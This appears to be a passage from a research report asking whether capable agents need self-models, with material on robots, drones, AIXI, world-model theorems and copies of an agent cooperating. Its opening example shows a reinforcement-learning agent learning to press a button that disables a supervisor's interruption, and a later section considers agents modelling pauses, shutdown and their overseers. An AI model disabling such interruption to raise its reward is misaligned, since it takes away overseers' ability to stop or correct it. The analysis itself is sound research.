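Suppose that reaching the goal adds 50 points to an agent's score and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes six steps, but a supervisor stops the agent halfway in half of all attempts. A successful attempt scores 44 and an interrupted one scores −3, so the average is 20.5. If the agent takes four extra steps to go over a button that disables the interruption, it always scores 40. An agent trained to maximise its average score will therefore learn to press the button.

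The agent can learn to press the button because pressing it raises the score. It doesn't have to represent a supervisor or know that it is the thing being switched off. The button is part of the grid, like a key that opens a door. AlphaZero could learn to play differently under supervision in the same way.

The outcome also depends on how the training treats interruptions. If the developers left interrupted attempts out of the data, the direct route would appear to score 44 every time, and the agent would take it instead of the detour, again without any model of switches or supervisors.

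Byrnes distinguishes stumbling on a trick from looking for one in advance. This agent finds the button by trial and error, and it can't prepare for an off-switch that has never affected its results. Restricting an agent to a grid or a board prevents it from planning ahead in that way, but it can still disable any safeguard the developers put there.

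## Robots and other physical controllers

A robot might seem to need a model of itself more than a chess program does, because its body has weight, responds late and can break. Ace, a table tennis robot from Sony, and MonoRace, a racing drone from Delft University of Technology, are two recent and highly skilled test cases. Ace has beaten professionals and MonoRace has beaten former world champions, though neither is better than people at every part of its sport.

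### Ace at table tennis

In top-level table tennis, the ball can travel at more than 20 metres per second, spin about 160 times a second and reach the other player in under a quarter of a second. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) describes Ace, a racket-holding robot arm that Sony built to handle these conditions. Six of its joints rotate, and two more slide the whole arm forwards, backwards and sideways. It can swing the racket at 22 metres per second and complete a stroke every 0.8 seconds.

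Nine cameras around the court locate the ball, and three more follow it with moving mirrors to measure its spin. A computer sends each joint a new target position every millisecond, and the arm follows with a delay of just under 6 milliseconds. At full speed, this delay leaves the racket 12.8 centimetres behind its target, or about three ball widths.

The engineers measured this delay in advance. For each joint, they fitted a small model that predicts the joint's actual position from the commands it receives. They checked the models on about a minute of recorded play and estimated an average error of roughly half a millimetre at the racket. They then used the models in a simulator to train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy had no training on the real robot before it played against people.

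Sony AI (2026) calls the method model-free and says it does not rely on pre-programmed models. A model-free policy picks actions directly, whereas MuZero looks ahead with a world model. Training still depended on an accurate model of the arm, but that model was in the simulator.

The first matches took place in April 2025, and *Nature* published the results a year later. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), a press release, explains that the "elite" players had each played for over ten years and trained for 20 hours a week on average, while the two professionals were active in the Japanese league. Ace has improved since then:

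| Date | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 5 elite players | Won 3 matches, lost 2 |
| April 2025 | 2 professionals | Lost both matches, won one game |
| December 2025 | 2 elite players | Beat both |
| December 2025 | 2 professionals | Beat one, lost to the other |
| March 2026 | 3 professionals | Beat each at least once |
| Spring 2026 | 9 professionals | Beat 8 |

The last row probably includes the three players from March. One of the eight was Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist who once ranked fifth in the world. Hirano estimated that Ace would rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. On that estimate, Ace is better than nearly everyone who plays the sport but worse than the best men. Mukai and colleagues think Ace could beat the top-ranked man with its present hardware after more training on match data, although they concede the best players might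 adapt to it.

Ace already served well in April 2025, winning 16 points directly from serves against the elite players, who together won eight that way. Ace also returned more than 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians per second, less than half the fastest spin in the sport.

According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace*, licensed umpires from the Japan Table Tennis Association refereed the April matches. As safety exceptions to the rules, players did not change ends and could not enter the opponent's side. Ace served with one hand from a cup that an automatic feeder filled. The official rules let a referee allow one-handed serves for players who cannot use both hands. Ace had an advantage over its opponents because its cameras measured spin directly, while people have to judge it by eye.

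Ace's body was built for this one sport, and no general-purpose body has reached the same level. *From Hitter to Player* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a humanoid robot taught to play using two policies. One moves the robot's 29 joints, and the other chooses where on the table to send the ball. The second policy receives 21 numbers: five recent ball positions, the positions of both players and the previous target. Only four of these numbers, for where the robot stands and where it last aimed, concern the robot itself. In simulation, this policy won 73% of points against a rule that always aimed away from the opponent. The real robot has played complete games only against a recreational player.

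### Racing drones from Swift to MonoRace

Human drone racers steer a drone through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. In the first academic competition for autonomous drones, in 2016, the top speed was 0.6 metres per second. By 2022, according to the survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), autonomous drones could fly much faster laps than expert pilots if an external motion capture system tracked the drones' position.

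Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, used only its own sensors to race three human champions. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) reports that it won 15 of 25 races against them. Its developers had used motion capture to train part of its perception, and the races took place on an indoor track in controlled conditions.

MonoRace competed under stricter conditions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers designed the drones and the track and banned external positioning systems, even during preparation. Each drone had one camera and a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) calls MonoRace's win the first by an autonomous drone over human champions in an international competition. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* that the scientific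 account appeared in *Science Robotics* in October 2026.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in two parts. One part estimates where the drone is. A neural network finds the gates in 90 images a second, and the program compares the gates' corners with a map of the track. Between images, the program updates the estimate using the motion sensor.

Each image arrives late, by 17 milliseconds in the team's simulations. At MonoRace's top speed of 28 metres per second, the drone covers almost half a metre in that time. The program therefore uses the image to correct its estimate of where the drone was when the camera took it, then recalculates the drone's movement since then. In simulation, this reduced the typical position error from 29 centimetres to 10.

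The other part is a control network that sets the power of the four motors 500 times a second. Its input is 24 numbers, including the drone's position, velocity and orientation, the speeds of its motors and the location of the next gate. The network has three layers of 64 units and about 10,000 parameters, compared with 15 million in the Generals.io agent. It learned entirely in simulation, with rewards mainly for progress towards the next gate and penalties for crashing or losing sight of the gate.

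The drone raced a different champion in each round of the knockout tournament:

| Round | MonoRace's time | Opponent | Opponent's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 s | Vicent | None recorded |
| Semi-final | 16.59 s | Killian | None recorded |
| Final | None recorded | Yuki | None recorded |

None of these heats has a time for both drones. The final has no time for either, so a faster finish cannot have decided it. The evidence that MonoRace was faster comes from comparing its time with those of human pilots in the other races, who took between 19.14 and 24.07 seconds. MonoRace was 2.5 seconds faster than the fastest of them. Both human pilots finished that 19.14-second race, less than 0.6 seconds apart, so they probably weren't just flying safely.

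MonoRace is thus superhuman at flying two fast laps of a mapped course with standard gates, but it is worse than people at much of the rest of drone racing. Bahnam and colleagues say that human pilots adapt to differently shaped gates without practice, whereas MonoRace relies on the gates being rectangular. It also cannot detect other drones, and in a race between four autonomous drones it flew into a slower one and came third.

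In the next contest, in January 2026, the human world champion MinChan Kim beat a drone from a different team, TII Racing, by five heats to four. According to A2RL, the league that runs the races, TII Racing's drone flew the fastest autonomous lap of the event, in 12.03 seconds, ahead of the Delft team's 12.83. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, reports that the drone clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover. A researcher on the TII Racing team said that Kim, unlike the drone, could recover after a fall, and that unfamiliar lighting or disturbance from a nearby drone could also make the drone lose control.

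### Plasma control

Reinforcement learning has also controlled a tokamak, a fusion device that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields and that no person could steer by hand. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a policy in simulation and then used it on a tokamak in Lausanne. The policy adjusted the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in a range of shapes and also held two separate plasmas at once.

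"Superhuman" means little here, because the alternative to the policy is a conventional automatic controller rather than a person. In 2024, Seo and colleagues reported a later controller, at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, that predicted a common type of plasma instability and steered the plasma away from it before it developed. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that is building its own tokamak.

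### How a controller copes with its own body

Ace's engineers measured one arm and trained a policy for it. If the arm's delay is the same in every simulated rally, the policy can learn to start its strokes early without an input that states the delay. AlphaGo Zero's position ratings similarly reflected the komi without an input that stated it. But a policy like this may fail if the body changes. A racing drone's body changes often, because its battery drains and a crash can shift its camera.

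The Delft team therefore trained its control networks across randomly varied physics, a method known as domain randomisation. At the start of each simulated flight, the software draws new values for properties such as drag, thrust and motor response, often up to 40% or 50% above or below the measured value. If $\xi$ stands for these values and $R$ for the total reward, training looks for the policy that does best on average:

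$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[R(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

Suppose that a drone's motor command $u$ produces an acceleration of $k u$, that $k$ is equally likely to be 8 or 12, and that the required acceleration is 6. For a policy without information about $k$, the command with the lowest average squared error is about 0.58, which gives an acceleration of 4.6 with the weak motor and 6.9 with the strong one. A policy with a memory can do better. If it sends 0.58 and measures 4.6, it can infer that $k$ is 8 and send 0.75 next time, which gives the required acceleration of 6.

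MonoRace's control network has no memory, so it learns a single policy that works on drones with different physical properties and corrects its errors as they appear. This tolerance seems to make it slower. The team's most reliable network trained with variations of about 50% in most properties and completed 38 of 43 flights, but its best time was about 23 seconds. The network that achieved 16.59 seconds trained with much smaller variations in several properties. The two networks also had different rewards, so the difference in variation alone may not explain the gap in speed.

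The position estimator, by contrast, contains an explicit model of the drone's body. In hard turns, the forces and vibrations exceeded what the accelerometer could measure, and the false readings made the position estimate drift until the drone crashed. The team added a check that compares each reading with the acceleration predicted by the training simulator's equations. If the two differ too much, the estimator uses the prediction instead of the reading. One of the competition networks crashed in two of four flights without this check and in none of three with it. This is a very small sample, but the flight logs also support the explanation that false readings caused the crashes, since the corrected estimate matched the actual path in a flight that had crashed.

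SkyDreamer, a later system from the same laboratory, estimates its own body's properties while it flies. Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) gave it a world model with a memory and trained that model in simulation to reproduce the drone's true position, velocity and physical properties. In real flight, the model has to infer these from outlines of the gates, rotation rates and motor speeds.

In simulated flights, SkyDreamer's estimates of thrust and top motor speed settled within about a second, before the drone reached the first gate. SkyDreamer also estimated the camera's angle to within about one degree. It did poorly on properties that affect its inputs less. Its estimates of drag were no better than guessing from the training range, and it could not accurately estimate how the motors turn the drone left or right.

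In one test, a failing battery lowered the motors' top speed by about 30% over five laps, to below anything in training. Training had also never included a property that changed during a flight. SkyDreamer's estimate of that speed followed the drop, and the drone changed its path and completed every lap. On three small tracks, it completed 75 laps without a crash. On a larger track, it crashed in one of six flights, when the drone's camera angle was outside the training range.

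Verraest and colleagues attribute this adaptability to the estimates. That is plausible for motor speed, but some training runs produced less accurate estimates without flying much worse. Good flying therefore does not seem to depend on all of them. Disabling one estimate during a flight would test this directly, much as Jenner and colleagues disabled an attention weight in Leela. SkyDreamer has not raced against people either, although it reached 21 metres per second, close to Swift's top speed.

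### Robots that learn the shape of their bodies

SkyDreamer can estimate only the properties its designers listed, but losing a leg changes a robot's structure. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot that had to find out how its parts fitted together. The robot moved and recorded how its body tilted. A program then generated several models of the body that could explain the readings, and chose a next movement for which the models gave different predictions. After repeating this several times, the robot used the best model to search in simulation for a way to walk, and then tried it.

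The researchers then removed part of a leg. The old model no longer matched the readings, so the program revised it and found a different gait. Nobody had to specify the damage, and the robot needed few attempts with its damaged body because most of the search took place in simulation.

Lipson's group has since replaced the tilt readings with video. In *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025) had a robot learn a model of its shape and movements from brief recordings of itself. The robot could then use the model to plan motions, detect when its body no longer matched the model, and recover from damage by updating it. Hu, Lin and Lipson present this as a step towards self-awareness. In this report's terms, it is a body model, with no information about who built the robot or why.

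A robot can recover from damage without an explicit model of the damage. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully and colleagues (2015) simulated thousands of gaits for an undamaged six-legged robot and stored how well each one worked. After being damaged, the robot tried promising gaits from this collection until one worked, usually in under two minutes, without diagnosing the fault. The collection still records what the robot's own body can do, so one could call it an implicit body model.

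None of these self-modelling robots is superhuman at any task. Ace and MonoRace reached their level of performance with body models that engineers wrote in advance. A learned model is most useful when the body changes in a way that nobody anticipated, but teams in a competition have time to inspect and repair their machines between matches.

### What engineers and referees supply

Physical control thus often needs a body model, in the simulator, the estimator or the controller's own memory. There is no sign that it needs situational awareness. The 24 inputs to MonoRace's control network do not indicate whether a flight is a practice lap or a final, and the network has no memory to track this.

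Distinguishing simulation from reality would not have helped the network in training either. It trained only in the simulator, so that fact never varied, like the identity of AlphaZero's developer. Randomising the physics works because the real drone then resembles another variation of the simulated one. A controller like SkyDreamer can detect that its motors are weaker than usual, but it treats this only as a property of the motors.

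People made the decisions that depended on the wider situation. Bahnam and colleagues had several control networks with different trade-offs between speed and reliability, and they flew one in the quarter-final and a faster one in the later rounds. Kim made such choices himself. In January 2026, he often let the drone lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. Knowing about the contest is a real advantage here, but the knowledge required is of the score and the opponent, which a drone could receive as extra inputs without knowing that it is an AI.

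Engineers also had to notice harm that the reward did not penalize. An early MonoRace policy overheated its motors by switching them rapidly between minimum and maximum power. The simulator did not model temperature, so the policy could not learn to avoid this until the team added a penalty for abrupt changes. SkyDreamer needed a similar correction. After a crash or repair, the Delft team also flew a lap with one of its safer networks and used the recording to recalculate the camera's angle.

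In Ace's matches, umpires enforced the rules, a separate computer kept the score, and a ban on entering the robot's side kept people away from the arm. Hardware can also have safeguards that don't involve the policy. When engineers had a commercial industrial robot swing a racket at high speed, overcoming air resistance took more force than the motors could provide, and the robot's alarm stopped it. In Lausanne, a conventional controller started each plasma and handed control to the learned policy at a set time.

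A robot working without these people would need more sensors and a broader reward, covering things like motor temperature or a person within reach of the arm. It would then have a better model of its body and surroundings, but it still would not need to represent who built it or how it was trained.

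## Theorems about when an agent must model itself

An example can show that one agent manages without a self-model, but not when a self-model becomes necessary. A few mathematical results bear on that question because they hold for every agent that meets certain conditions. Their relevance to real tasks depends on how well those tasks fit the conditions.

### AIXI, an agent outside its environment

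AIXI is an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. At the start it knows nothing about its environment except that some computer program generates it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice of action at step $k$ of $m$ as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

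The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, and $q$ is a program that takes the agent's actions and returns observations $o$ and rewards $r$. AIXI considers every program that fits what it has seen so far. A program of $\ell$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count for more. AIXI then picks the action that leads to the most reward on average across these programs, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

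Suppose that only two programs still fit, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and that one step remains. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Pressing left earns 1 point under the first program and 0 under the second, while pressing right earns 0 under the first and 3 under the second. Pressing left therefore earns 0.8 points on average and pressing right earns 0.6, so AIXI presses left.

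*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) states that no other agent matches or beats AIXI in every environment. It also describes AIXI as closer to a definition than an algorithm, since no computer can carry out its calculation exactly.

AIXI meets this standard with almost no self-model. Each program $q$ receives the actions as inputs rather than generating them, so AIXI has no hypotheses about where its own actions come from. The formula's only assumption about the agent, expressed by the max operators for later steps, is that it will keep choosing well. AlphaZero's search relies on a similar assumption.

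That assumption is safe as long as nothing in the environment can interfere with the agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can overwrite the player's mind. The game cannot contain a copy of the player either. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could generate, and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of those environments contains another AIXI or a perfect predictor of one.

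AIXI shows that an agent can be optimal without a self-model if the environment cannot alter, copy or predict it. Chess and Go programs meet the first condition because no legal move alters the opponent's network. They do not always meet the other two, since KataGo's adversary used a copy of KataGo's policy output to predict its replies. Under the minimax theorem, only a perfect player could have safely ignored being predicted.

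### When the agent is part of its environment

An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts in. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy has no clean boundary between what she controls and what she observes. She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same parts as everything else, so other things can damage her and she can rebuild herself. Her world may also contain other agents that run the same code as she does.

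Emmy seems to need a self-model, but more self-knowledge is not always better, at least for some simple designs. Demski and Garrabrant show this with a problem in which an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill.

Suppose the agent evaluates its options with ordinary conditional probabilities. The probability of getting $10 if it takes the ten is

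$$P(\text{gets } 10 \mid \text{takes } 10) = \frac{P(\text{gets } 10 \text{ and takes } 10)}{P(\text{takes } 10)}$$

If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain it will take the five, the right-hand side is 0/0, so the agent has no estimate of what the ten would be worth.

A second design is an agent that knows its own source code and searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it finds such a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. If it found a proof of "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", it would take the five. The statement would then be true, because the agent would get 5 and would not take the ten, and logic counts an "if" sentence as true whenever its first half is false.

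So the agent can prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five, and more thinking does not help because the proof is valid.

An agent like AIXI avoids both problems because it treats the payment as a function of its action and compares the two values. It can do this because it doesn't represent its own decision as a fact about the world. People also take the ten while knowing a good deal about themselves, so self-knowledge doesn't necessarily prevent an agent from choosing correctly. But an agent with a self-model needs some way to consider actions it expects not to take.

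### Agents that predict their own actions

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggested treating the agent's actions as something to predict. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own actions instead of doing long-range planning. It keeps one set of hypotheses about the environment, written $\xi$, as in AIXI, and another about its own policy, written $\zeta$. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that candidate policies gain weight according to how well they predict the agent's actions.

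To choose an action, Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead:

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a}\, Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h_t, a)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, and $Q$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI has to search through every sequence of later actions, while Self-AIXI only has to predict what it would probably do.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why one step of planning can be enough. The agent first improves on its habits by planning one step ahead. Its predictions of its own actions then come to include that improvement, so planning one step beyond them amounts to planning two steps ahead. This can repeat indefinitely. The paper compares this process to the way MuZero learns from its own search.

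Under suitable assumptions, Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's. Self-prediction can therefore replace a huge amount of computation, but it does not make the agent perform better than AIXI, which does not use it. This matters for the extrapolation claim because real agents have limited computing power. A self-model could still be the least computationally demanding way for a real agent to plan well, even if no ideal agent needs one.

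Later work has found problems with the assumptions behind Self-AIXI. The agent's own policy has to be among the policies it considers, and the original work did not show how to arrange this. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) solves this problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) argues that the original optimality proof relies on unjustified assumptions, and proposes fixing this by having the agent occasionally try an action at random. Meulemans and colleagues found that another condition in the original argument fails for the very broad, simplicity-weighted sets of hypotheses that AIXI uses.

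Self-AIXI is still not part of its environment. Its hypotheses about itself are separate from its hypotheses about the world, so what it learns about its own behaviour does not change its predictions about anything else.

Wyeth and Hutter studied a variant without this separation. Joint AIXI treats its actions and observations as a single stream of data and looks for programs that generate the whole stream. They tested it in about the simplest environment possible, where each reward, 0 or 1, equals the agent's last action. AIXI learns this rule with its own set of hypotheses. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's confidence that the rule will continue to hold never settles at 100%. These sequences follow no computable rule, and a model that has to account for the actions as well as the rewards can fail to isolate the simple relationship between them.

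Wyeth and Hutter point out that joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence, because an adversary chooses the actions in the proof. They also show that a standard adjustment to the probabilities restores learning in environments without randomness. Even so, joint AIXI lacks a guarantee that AIXI has, because it merges the self-model with the world model.

### What competence at many goals requires

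AIXI has a world model by definition. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start from behaviour instead and ask what an agent must have learned if it can reach a wide range of goals.

A goal here is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the charging station, then pick up the parcel", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, $n$. The agent's success rate on each goal only has to be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible rate. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.5, a 40% success rate is enough.

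Let $P$ be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The theorem says that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of this probability, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

| True probability $P$ | Goal depth $n$ | Shortfall $\delta$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 0 | 0.22 |
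| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | 0.014 |

The third row shows that even an agent with half the best possible success rate must have learned a fairly accurate model if it can handle long goals. In the last row, the event has a probability of 1% and the permitted error is larger than that, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen. Reducing the error to a tenth of the event's probability would require goals with almost 20,000 sub-goals.

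The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and an observer wants to extract this number from a robot. The observer offers a choice between two goals for ten pushes: the door opens at most $k$ times, or it opens more than $k$ times. The robot must signal its choice with its first action. If $k$ is 6, "more than 6" succeeds 65% of the time and "at most 6" succeeds 35% of the time, so a perfect robot chooses "more than 6". If $k$ is 7, it chooses "at most 7", which succeeds 62% of the time. The robot's preference switches at 7 out of 10, which reveals the probability of 0.7.

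A robot with a $\delta$ of 0.5 may choose wrongly at 6 and 7, where the two options are close. At 5 and 8, the better option succeeds about 85% of the time and the worse one only about 15%, so the robot still has to choose correctly. The observer can then infer from the switch that the probability is roughly between 0.6 and 0.8. Longer series of pushes narrow the range.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that its probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the complete state at every step and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on agents that did not meet the theorem's competence assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The procedure still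 recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only at goals it must reach immediately after its first action. Such an agent has to identify the best action, but not how likely that action is to succeed. It makes the same choice whether two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1%.

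They take the theorem to mean that no one can build a general agent without a world model. They add that the policy contains this information but the agent need not use it to plan, and that the theorem does not describe what the agent itself believes. The theorem also has little bearing on the game programs. AlphaZero pursues a single goal and can't be given another, such as losing a bishop twice and then winning, so the theorem doesn't let us infer from its success what else it must have learned.

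### The 2026 extension

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, allowing the agent to choose its actions partly at random and to see only part of the state.

Randomness weakens the result slightly. The agent must now achieve more than half of the best possible success rate ($\delta$ below 0.5), because an agent that flips a coin between the two goals always achieves at least half, and its choices reveal nothing. With a probability of 0.5, a $\delta$ of 0 and goals of depth 201, the original error bound is 0.05 and the new one is about 0.07.

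For agents that do not randomise, Cifuentes's procedure also needs far fewer goals, and each goal has at most two alternative sequences, compared with a huge number in the original procedure. The permitted error also falls faster, roughly in proportion to $\log n / n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

In the extension to hidden states, a near-optimal policy still determines the environment's probabilities even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that, after the first action, the best strategy for these particular goals is to wander at random until the required events have happened. The agent's only real decision is to pick the likelier goal at the start, and it can succeed without ever finding out that it has.

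The theorem holds because the goals refer to the true states. If they refer only to what the agent observes, an agent that observes nothing useful can be optimal without containing any information about the world behind its observations. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long could also make the theorem false, since moving at random would no longer be a good strategy.

### Whether the theorem covers the agent itself

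Neither version of the theorem mentions self-models. One can still argue that both apply to self-models in some cases, because an agent's hardware and overseers can be part of the environment's state. The argument below is an inference from the theorem, and neither Richens nor Cifuentes proves it.

Suppose a supervisor pauses a warehouse robot 20% of the times it crosses a yellow line, and restarts it a minute later. If "paused" is one of the states, the theorem covers this probability of 0.2. The policy of a robot that is near-optimal at goals of depth 101, including goals about how often it gets paused, must determine this probability to within about 0.06. The same goes for the chance that its battery runs out on a long trip or that its gripper slips.

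The robot needs to be competent at goals that involve these events. A robot that only delivers parcels along one route might do this well without distinguishing a pause from a blocked corridor. The inference is therefore strongest for an agent that has to handle many different instructions, some of which depend on its own condition or its overseers' actions.

Several assumptions limit the inference. The most important is that the agent can get from any state to any other, which holds for a pause but not for permanent shutdown. The theorem is also about a single policy throughout, so it doesn't cover retraining that replaces the agent's policy. Permanent shutdown and such retraining are the two interventions that matter most for oversight. Both may also be rare, and the theorem lets an agent ignore rare events unless its goals are very long.

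The probabilities must also stay fixed. A supervisor who becomes stricter after each incident violates this assumption unless the state includes the supervisor's current strictness. Adding such details can make the assumption hold in principle, but the number of states grows quickly, and the agent has to be competent at goals about all of them.

An overseer's intentions are usually hidden as well. Cifuentes's extension covers hidden states only if the goals refer to them. If a business agent's goal is for a certain profit figure to appear in the accounts, that goal is about an observation, so the extension does not imply that the agent has learned what the auditors think of it.

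Hardware can vary too. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) assumes an agent with one fixed body for simplicity, but notes that the dynamics could be made to depend on a variable for the body. An agent that works in many bodies would then have to find out which one it has, as SkyDreamer does when it estimates its motors' strength. Similarly, an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned its causal structure, which a fixed environment doesn't always require.

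Where the inference holds, the agent must model its body and how its overseers behave, but it need not know that the paused robot is the one making the predictions. In the theorem, "paused" is an ordinary state, just as the off-switch was an ordinary button in the grid experiment. The agent would need to model facts about its training or about being an AI only if they affected what happens next.

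### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

The agent in the theorem is the only one of its kind in its world. When the world contains copies of the agent, a self-model becomes useful in another way.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues use, from one player's point of view:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
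|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

An agent that treats itself as separate from the other player will defect. If the other player cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating earns $2q$ on average and defecting earns $3q + (1-q) = 1 + 2q$, which is 1 more for any $q$. Two copies that both reason this way earn 1 each, although they would earn 2 each if both cooperated.

An embedded agent in the sense of Meulemans and colleagues predicts its own actions and the other player's with a single model, so it treats its own choice as evidence about what the other player will do. If it is certain that the other player is a copy of itself, it expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. It reasons that two identical programs in identical situations will do the same thing, not that its choice causes the other's.

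The agent need not be certain that the other player is a copy. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to this. If the other player is a copy, cooperating is better by 1, and if not, defecting is better by 1. The expected advantage of cooperating is therefore $p - (1-p)$, and the agent cooperates if $p$ is above one half.

Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated version in which each agent cares only about the current round, so neither has any reason to build a reputation. Before the first round, each agent assigns probability $\alpha$ to facing a copy of itself and the remaining probability to facing a policy drawn at random from a long list. The agents are in fact identical, so their moves always match, and each match is evidence that they are copies.

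How strong this evidence is depends on $m$, the chance that a random policy from the list would have made the moves seen so far. Two copies need only one policy that fits, but two unrelated players need two. The probability of facing a copy is thus

$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m}$$

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.3 and that $m$ halves after each of the first two rounds:

| Round | $m$ | Probability of facing a copy | Both agents' choice |
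|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | Defect |
| 2 | 0.5 | 46% | Defect |
| 3 | 0.25 | 63% | Cooperate |

From then on they always cooperate, because $m$ can only fall. A weaker initial belief can lead to permanent defection. If policies that would defect in every round against a defector make up 10% of the list by weight, $m$ never drops below 0.1 while both players defect. Agents that start with $\alpha$ below about 9% then never become confident enough to cooperate.

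Meulemans and colleagues justify a high starting belief on grounds of simplicity. A world with two identical agents takes about half as much code to describe as a world with two different agents of similar complexity. They also think the case matters in practice, because companies are deploying many AI agents that share the same model.

Philosophers have long disputed whether cooperating is rational. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes, so it should defect. Under evidential decision theory, it should choose the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. Meulemans and colleagues build on the evidential theory, partly because it makes this kind of cooperation possible and partly because today's prediction models estimate the kind of conditional probabilities it uses.

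They also describe a case that weakens the argument for self-models. In it, an agent treats itself as separate from its environment but considers one extra hypothesis, that the environment copies whatever it does. This agent comes to cooperate under the same conditions as the embedded one, although it wrongly believes that its choice causes the other player's. No move in the game contradicts this belief. More generally, for any embedded agent that plans optimally, one can construct a separate agent that behaves identically by giving it the embedded agent's predictions as its environment.

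Cooperation between copies therefore doesn't prove that either has a self-model. A self-model gives an agent a principled reason to expect matching choices, while an agent without one needs its designer to add an odd hypothesis and give it enough weight. A designer who knows that copies will meet could do that, but it is harder to do in advance for every way in which agents might resemble each other.

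A self-model can also mislead. Agents of both kinds can get trapped by a belief that any departure from their habits would end in disaster, because the belief keeps them from trying anything that could refute it. Meulemans and colleagues suspect that embedded agents are more prone to this, because they can take the mere fact that they acted unusually as evidence that they live in a bad world.

None of this arises for programs like AlphaZero, even though they train by playing against copies of themselves. The two sides in a zero-sum game have nothing to gain from cooperating.

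### Forecasts that change the outcome

An agent's outputs can also affect what it is trying to predict, even when there are no copies of the agent. A forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers to another road, and a forecast of rising prices can lead people to buy. This is called performative prediction.

Suppose the outcome is always 10 plus half the published forecast. A program that learns only from past outcomes first forecasts 0, and the outcome is 10. Its developers retrain it on this result, so it forecasts 10, and the outcome is 15. With further retraining, the next forecasts are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20, where the forecast and the outcome are equal. The program's error shrinks toward zero even though it doesn't represent itself or its influence on the outcome.

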